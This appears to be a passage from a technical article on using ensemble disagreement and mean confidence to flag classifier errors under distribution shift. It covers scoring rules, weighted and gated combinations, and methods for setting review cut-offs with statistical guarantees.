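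The problem arises with inputs that occur in both the known and the new data. Suppose there are ten classes and one input is twice as common in the new data as in the known data. The new classifier should disagree with the original answer on this input, since that adds more disagreement on new data than on known data. But Ginsberg's loss rewards spreading probability evenly over the other nine classes. When it is combined with the usual loss for agreement on known data, the total is lowest when the original answer has a probability of 1/3 and each other class has 0.074, so the original answer is still the most probable and the classifier agrees with it.

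Marchant and colleagues propose a different disagreement loss,

−log(1 − p)

where p is the new classifier's probability for the original answer. It penalizes that probability and leaves the rest free. They state that minimizing it, together with the agreement loss, always maximizes disagreement.

The example suggests that this guarantee needs another condition. The new loss is also lowest at p = 1/3, no matter how the remaining 2/3 is divided. The classifier disagrees if one other class gets most of that 2/3, but still agrees if nine classes share it equally. Counting every p below 1/2 as disagreement would make the extra condition unnecessary.

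The new loss worked better in experiments. It produced more disagreement than one of the older losses in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. For detecting a shift in heart disease records, it raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 with 10 patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20. These AUROCs measure how well the test detects a shifted batch, not how well it identifies patients whose predictions are wrong.

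### Why disagreement can predict accuracy without finding the errors

A dataset's disagreement rate can match its error rate even if the disagreements fall on the wrong inputs. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four inputs, on which a classifier and a check model each make two errors:

| Input | Classifier | Check model | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
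| 3 | Wrong | Right | No |
| 4 | Right | Wrong | No |

The members agree on half the inputs, which matches the classifier's accuracy because the missed error on input 2 and the false alarm on input 4 cancel out. Flagging the two inputs where they disagree catches one error and one correct answer, which is no better than choosing two inputs at random.

For two classes, the shared-error identity shows when this works:

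disagreement rate − classifier's error rate = check model's error rate − 2 × rate at which both are wrong

The disagreement rate equals the classifier's error rate when the classifier shares exactly half of the check model's errors. This was true of the 1,000 familiar inputs in the first example, where both rates were 10%. After the shift, the members shared five sixths of their errors, so the disagreement rate stayed at 10% while the error rate rose to 30%.

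Calibration can also make the estimate correct. If the classifier is right on 80% of the inputs where 80% of the check models agree with it, and similarly at every other level of agreement, the average agreement equals the accuracy. This condition often fails under distribution shift.

*Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) tested a method that corrects for part of the problem. The study measured disagreement between all 171 pairs of 19 image classifiers on original and corrupted CIFAR photographs. For some corruptions, plotting each pair's disagreement on the corrupted photographs against its disagreement on the originals gives a straight line, and the classifiers' error rates fall on nearly the same line. One can then fit the line without labels for the corrupted photographs and use it to estimate a classifier's error rate on them from its known error rate on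 the originals.

A measure that compares full probabilities gave the best estimates on 17 of the 22 mild corruptions where the line fitted well. Over all the CIFAR-10 corruptions, comparing only the answers gave a lower median error, 8% of the true value versus 10%. The straight-line relationship weakened for every measure as the classifiers became less calibrated.

Researchers are also developing estimates that don't depend on disagreement. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) uses the proportions of labels in the training data as a reference. Most of its error-rate estimates were within 0.1 of the true value, and they did not clearly worsen as the mix of predicted labels changed.

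## Can the two statistics be combined, and does a cut-off survive the shift?

Total uncertainty already includes disagreement, with the same weight as the members' own uncertainty. A more general score multiplies the variance by a weight w:

w × v + average of p(1 − p)

At a decision threshold of 0.5, w = 1 gives the same ranking as the mean score, while a very large w ranks almost entirely by variance. Setting w above 1 can help if inputs with more disagreement are wrong more often than expected from their averages.

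### How much weight should disagreement have?

The four invented inputs from earlier show how delicate the choice can be. Suppose again that a shift has raised the risk of the split input to 40%:

| | Undecided | Split | Leaning | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of error after the shift | 50% | 40% | 30% | 2% |
| Score with w = 1 | 0.250 | 0.177 | 0.210 | 0.020 |
| Score with w = 1.4 | 0.250 | 0.229 | 0.210 | 0.020 |
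| Score with w = 3 | 0.250 | 0.436 | 0.212 | 0.020 |

Only weights between about 1.26 and 1.56 put all four inputs in the right order. Finding such a weight requires labeled errors, and the range could change under a different shift.

Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, tested different weights on three medical tasks without a shift. They measured the area between the actual and ideal curves of performance on retained predictions, so lower is better. The best weights were between about 1.5 and 4, but the gain over equal weights was small. On blood test images, the area fell from 2.18 to 2.14 thousandths, and on medical questions from 100.85 to 100.58. Using the variance alone raised the area to 4.89 and about 111, respectively.

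The average member uncertainty in these figures came from a second ensemble, fine-tuned on the votes of several experts, so the figures don't quite describe a reweighted mean score. With one ordinary ensemble, total uncertainty ranked errors slightly better than the variance did (AUROC 0.900 against 0.888 on the blood images, and 0.709 against 0.702 on the questions). The variance was better on one task, outlining parts of the eye in retinal photographs.

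The best weight also depends on the data. *CUPID* (2026) estimates both kinds of uncertainty with an add-on to a single model. Its "aleatoric" score was best at finding errors in glaucoma detection, and its "epistemic" score was best for skin lesions. Detavernier and De Bock averaged each input's ranks by uncertainty and by robustness, and also concluded that the weight should depend on the dataset.

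### The variance-gated margin score

Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg (2026), in *Variance-Gated Ensembles*, combine the two statistics without a weighted sum. Let m₁ and m₂ be the two largest average probabilities, and s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the members' predictions for those classes. The score first compares the lead of the top class with the disagreement about it:

r = (m₁ − m₂)/(s₁ + s₂)

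A tiny constant prevents division by zero. The final score is

1 − m₁ × (1 − e^(−r))

The factor in parentheses is the gate. When the lead is large compared with the disagreement, the gate is close to 1 and the uncertainty score is about one minus the largest average probability. When the disagreement is large, the gate shrinks and the score rises.

Here are three invented inputs to a two-class, five-member ensemble. The first two have the same average but different spreads:

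| | Close agreement | One dissenter | Unanimous near-tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' probabilities for the top class | 0.76, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 | Four at 0.95, one at 0.20 | All 0.51 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Standard deviation | 0.032 | 0.335 | 0 |
| Ratio, r | 9.5 | 0.89 | About 100 |
| Gate | 0.9999 | 0.59 | 1 |
| Variance-gated score | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| One minus largest average probability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.49 |

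The near-tie shows why the ratio would be a poor score by itself. The ensemble members agree so closely on this input that the ratio is very high, although their answer is little better than chance. Multiplying the gate by m₁ corrects this by giving the near-tie a much higher uncertainty score than the first input.

In the last two columns, the gated score ranks the dissenter's input as more uncertain than the near-tie, although the averages imply an error rate of 20% for the dissenter's input and 49% for the near-tie. This ranking is an improvement only if lone dissenters are right far more often than their share of the average implies. The gate therefore relies on a strong assumption about disagreement and uses no labels to check it.

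The published experiments don't check it either. For a deep ensemble of five networks, the gated score's rank correlation with mutual information was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.77 on CIFAR-100. In a 2025 paper on the same idea, Gillis and colleagues used dropout to produce the ensemble members and found that gated and standard measures, including the entropy of the average, agreed on roughly the 1,500 most uncertain of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Agreement between scores doesn't show which one finds more errors.

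A second test measured how much of a score's total falls on the inputs it ranks highest. Mutual information did better than the gated score for deep ensembles on both datasets (0.775 versus 0.759, and 0.591 versus 0.549). But this measure uses no error labels, and squaring every score would usually raise the result without changing the ranking.

The only test under shift was novelty detection, in which networks trained on house numbers had to pick out CIFAR-10 photographs. With last-layer ensembles of five, the gated score had an AUROC of 0.941, and its lead over mutual information was within the variation between runs. When dropout was used to make the output layers differ, the gated score led all three disagreement scores by about 0.02, more than the variation between runs. The test did not include a mean score, so it is unclear whether this lead came from the gate or simply from the average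 probability.

Gillis and colleagues say the score complements existing measures and takes less computation. It is faster than comparing every pair of members, but its advantage over mutual information is negligible compared with the time it takes to run five networks. With five members and 1,000 classes, the score took 0.5 microseconds per input and mutual information took 0.8.

### Two-stage rules and learned combinations

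A two-stage rule avoids putting both statistics on one scale. It first rejects any input with a disagreement score above a cut-off, then uses the average probability to decide about the rest. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) describes the general form, in which the first stage rejects unfamiliar inputs and the second handles ambiguous ones. The rule suits a system that must reject unfamiliar inputs even when it is confident, but it needs two cut-offs, and either can fail after a shift.

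Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts*, tested a related method called HUQ. It ranks familiar inputs by the largest probability, and unfamiliar ones by a weighted average of their positions in two rankings. Its first stage measures distance from the training data, not ensemble disagreement. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, the results were mixed:

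| Score | Predicting death in hospital | Diagnoses from outpatient visits |
|---|---|---|
| Largest average probability over dropout passes | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Variance over dropout passes | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Best of three versions of HUQ | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing the best of three versions slightly overstates HUQ's performance. In tests by Khalin and colleagues that involved no distribution shift, HUQ did worse than an ordinary ensemble's total uncertainty on both classification tasks and worse than a single model's confidence on the medical questions.

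A learned combination lets labeled errors decide how the two statistics count. Let u be one minus the largest average probability and x its log-odds, log(u/(1 − u)). A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an error as

a + b × x + c × v

If the averages are correct, then a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, and the model reproduces the mean score. A clearly positive c means that inputs with more disagreement are riskier than their mean scores indicate. The ranking depends only on b and c, so a shift that changes only a leaves the ranking intact but makes every predicted error rate wrong.

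Heng and Soh provide some evidence for combining scores under shift, though they did not test an ensemble's mean and variance. They tested an image model trained on captioned pictures, on ImageNet and three shifted versions of it. The gap between the two largest raw outputs had an average AURC of 0.0739. Adding the largest probability lowered this only to 0.0735, while adding a measure of distance to training images lowered it to 0.0643. The second score helped much more when it added different information. The ensemble's mean and variance come from the same predictions, so we expect smaller gains from combining them. In the retinopathy study, flagging every image on either list caught few extra cases.

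Their combination of the gap and distance still did better than the gap alone with 1% of ImageNet's labeled training images, and about equally well with 0.1%, or roughly one image per class. They set the weight simply by giving the two scores similar magnitudes.

Another option is to convert each score into a probability of failure before combining them. *Dual-Side Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) does this with a "noisy-OR", which treats the scores as independent causes of failure. Probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 give a combined probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.44. This would count the same disagreement twice if applied to the mean and variance of one ensemble.

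In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) come closest to testing these scores on a new source of text. They trained a multilingual model to separate simple sentences from complex ones, then applied it to encyclopedia and news text, some of it in new languages. On familiar text, withholding the 10% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85, and no score clearly outperformed the others. The gains were smaller on the new text. Largest probability and entropy, averaged over 20 dropout passes, still worked comparatively well there, while distance scores sometimes made the results worse. Khallaf and Sharoff also warn that the variance and mutual information were sensitive to the shift. Their ensemble members were dropout passes, so a standard deep ensemble might behave differently.

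None of these studies fits a learned combination to an ensemble's mean and variance and then tests it on a new domain.

### A cut-off can fail while the ranking holds

AUROC and AURC measure how well a score ranks the inputs. A working system usually also needs a cut-off, which developers tend to set on source data (data from before the shift). If the shift raises or lowers all the scores, the same cut-off flags a different share of inputs.

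Suppose the scores on source data follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 0.84 then flags 20% of inputs. If a shift adds 1.5 to every score, the same cut-off flags about 75%. The order of the inputs hasn't changed, so a ranking measure would not reveal the problem, but the reviewers now have nearly four times as many inputs to check.

If every score instead falls by 1.5, the cut-off flags about 1% of inputs. If the shift has also raised the error rate to 30%, the system flags about 10 of every 1,000 inputs and misses at least 290 of the 300 errors, even with a perfect ranking. This failure is more dangerous because a shorter review list looks like an improvement. A mean score could fall this way when the members become more confident as they get less accurate, as most methods did with one kind of distorted sound in the COVID-19 study. The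 variance could fall when a shift makes the members agree on a wrong answer.

The first kind of failure is well documented. In the thyroid study, far fewer scans from the new source passed the first step. *Enhancing Decision-Making in Windows PE Malware Classification During Dataset Shifts* (2025) also found that rules based on ensemble uncertainty became more cautious on a newer collection of software. One of these rules accepted more wrong predictions than a simple probability threshold on the original collection but did better on the newer one, so a test on the original collection alone would have favored the threshold.

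### Four ways to set a cut-off for new data

| Approach | What it needs | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | Labeled inputs from the new domain | Error rate among retained predictions |
| Fixed review budget | A batch of unlabeled new inputs | Number of reviews |
| Held-out subgroups | Labeled data from several known domains | Error rate, if the new domain resembles the known ones |
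| Reweighted guarantee | Labeled source data, unlabeled new data and a limit on how much the two differ | Error rate, if only the mix of inputs has changed |

Recalibrating the cut-off is the most dependable option. A source cut-off may still work in the new domain, but developers must either test whether it does or justify it with an extra assumption about the shift, as *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues for a related kind of guarantee. *SIFT* (2026), which concerns checks on the written reasoning of language models, describes how to choose a cut-off from labeled data. For each candidate cut-off, developers count the errors among the retained inputs and compute an upper limit on the true error rate. They then choose the cut-off that retains the most inputs while keeping this limit below the target.

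The upper limit on the error rate can be much higher than the observed rate. With 3 errors among 100 retained inputs, the 95% upper limit is 7.6%. To show that the error rate is below 5%, we need at least 59 retained inputs with no errors. Trying ten candidate cut-offs makes it more likely that one will pass by chance, and a simple correction for this raises the number from 59 to 104. The limit applies only if the labelled inputs are a random sample of the new domain.

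A fixed review budget needs no labels. The system ranks each day's inputs by score and flags, say, the top 20%, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which inputs it flags. But the budget doesn't grow when errors become more common. If 400 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 200 reviews can catch at most half of the errors, leaving at least 25% of the other 800 answers wrong.

Some methods that use no new labels try to control more than the number of reviews. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) analyzes cut-offs set by treating the classifier's own answers on the new data as provisional labels. The guarantee is weaker than the nominal one and depends on how well the model did on source data and how large the shift is.

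The third approach imitates the shift by leaving out one known domain at a time, like the subgroup-wise cross-validation in the fault studies. Suppose that, in three hospitals, an error rate of 5% requires uncertainty cut-offs of 0.30, 0.27 and 0.22. A cautious developer would use 0.22 in a fourth hospital. If the four hospitals are like random draws from the same population, the new one still has a one in four chance of needing a cut-off below 0.22. With nine known hospitals, the chance of needing a stricter cut-off than any of theirs falls to one in ten.

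### What a statistical guarantee assumes

Most guarantees for selective prediction under shift assume covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label for a given input stays the same. One can then estimate the new error rate from source labels by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common.

For example, suppose a cut-off retains 900 sharp photographs with 18 errors and 100 blurred ones with 20 errors, for an error rate of 3.8%. In the new domain, half of the retained photographs are blurred, so each blurred source photograph gets a weight of 5 and each sharp one a weight of 0.56. The estimated error rate rises to 11%, and most of that estimate comes from only 100 photographs. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that large weights can therefore require more calibration data, and that capping them makes the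 estimate steadier but generally biased.

An error guarantee can also be useless, because a system can meet it by answering almost nothing. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets both a maximum error rate among the answers and a minimum share of inputs answered. The method either certifies a cut-off that meets both limits or certifies none. It needs labeled source data to check the error rate and unlabeled new data to check the share answered. The number of labels required grows as the target approaches the limit of what is achievable, and halving the remaining margin takes roughly four times as many.

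They also prove that if only a maximum for the weights is known, no method can always certify the two promises without further assumptions, however much data it has. Their practical version assumes that developers can define groups of inputs in advance and that the shift changes only the proportions of those groups.

In 1,024 simulated settings, the version with exact weights certified a cut-off in 583 and the version with estimated weights in only 8. Neither version violated a requirement in any setting it certified. An ordinary rule that treated its estimates as exact clearly violated the requirements in 662 settings. When Liu and colleagues tried the method on a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news, it certified no cut-off. A later check suggested that no cut-off could have met both requirements. When the method certifies nothing, the operator needs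 to collect labels or accept a lower target.

These guarantees don't cover the situation where the variance looked most useful. If a type of fault never occurs in the source data, no weight can make up for the missing examples, because the required ratio of new to source frequency is infinite. The covariate shift assumption also fails if the same reading starts to mean something different, for instance after a sensor is replaced. Only labels from the new domain, or a very good substitute, can show the error rate then.

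### Choosing a score with held-out domains

Khallaf and Sharoff found that success on familiar data didn't reliably carry over to new text, and the malware study found the same for acceptance rules. A random split of the available data is therefore a poor way to choose between the mean and the variance. The following procedure uses differences between known domains as a stand-in for the next shift:

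1. **Divide the labeled data by domain.** Use hospitals, machines, seasons or fault types, whichever is most like the change expected in use. Set one domain aside for a final check.
2. **Leave out one of the remaining domains at a time.** Train the ensemble on the others, with the same method and number of members planned for use. Repeat with different random seeds if possible.
3. **Compute every score from the same predictions.** Include one minus the largest average probability, the variance and any combination under consideration. Fit weights by leaving out domains within the training data, so that the test domain plays no part.
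4. **Compare the scores at the planned number of reviews.** Count the errors each one catches in the held-out domain, and report AUROC and AUGRC as well. If people already review every positive answer, compare the scores on negative answers only. *ALARM* (2025), a system for monitoring scenes with several uncertainty scores, finds a separate set of best weights for each review rate, so a comparison at 5% may not hold at 20%.
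5. **Look at each domain separately.** One large domain can dominate a pooled result. With four domains, two equally good scores would still give one of them a clean sweep about one time in eight.
6. **Use the mean score unless another one wins consistently and by a useful margin.** The mean needs no fitted weight and is less noisy in a small ensemble. If the variance wins only on unseen fault types, a few reviews reserved for high-variance inputs may be better than replacing the mean altogether.
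7. **Set the cut-off separately.** Choose one of the four approaches above, apply it to the domain set aside in step 1, and record both the share flagged and the error rate among the rest.

Once the system is running, a change in the share of flagged inputs gives an early warning without any labelling. A stable share is weaker evidence, because the error rate can rise while the share stays the same. Reviewers should therefore also label a small random sample of the unflagged inputs. If a sample of 60 contains no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate among unflagged inputs is just under 5%.
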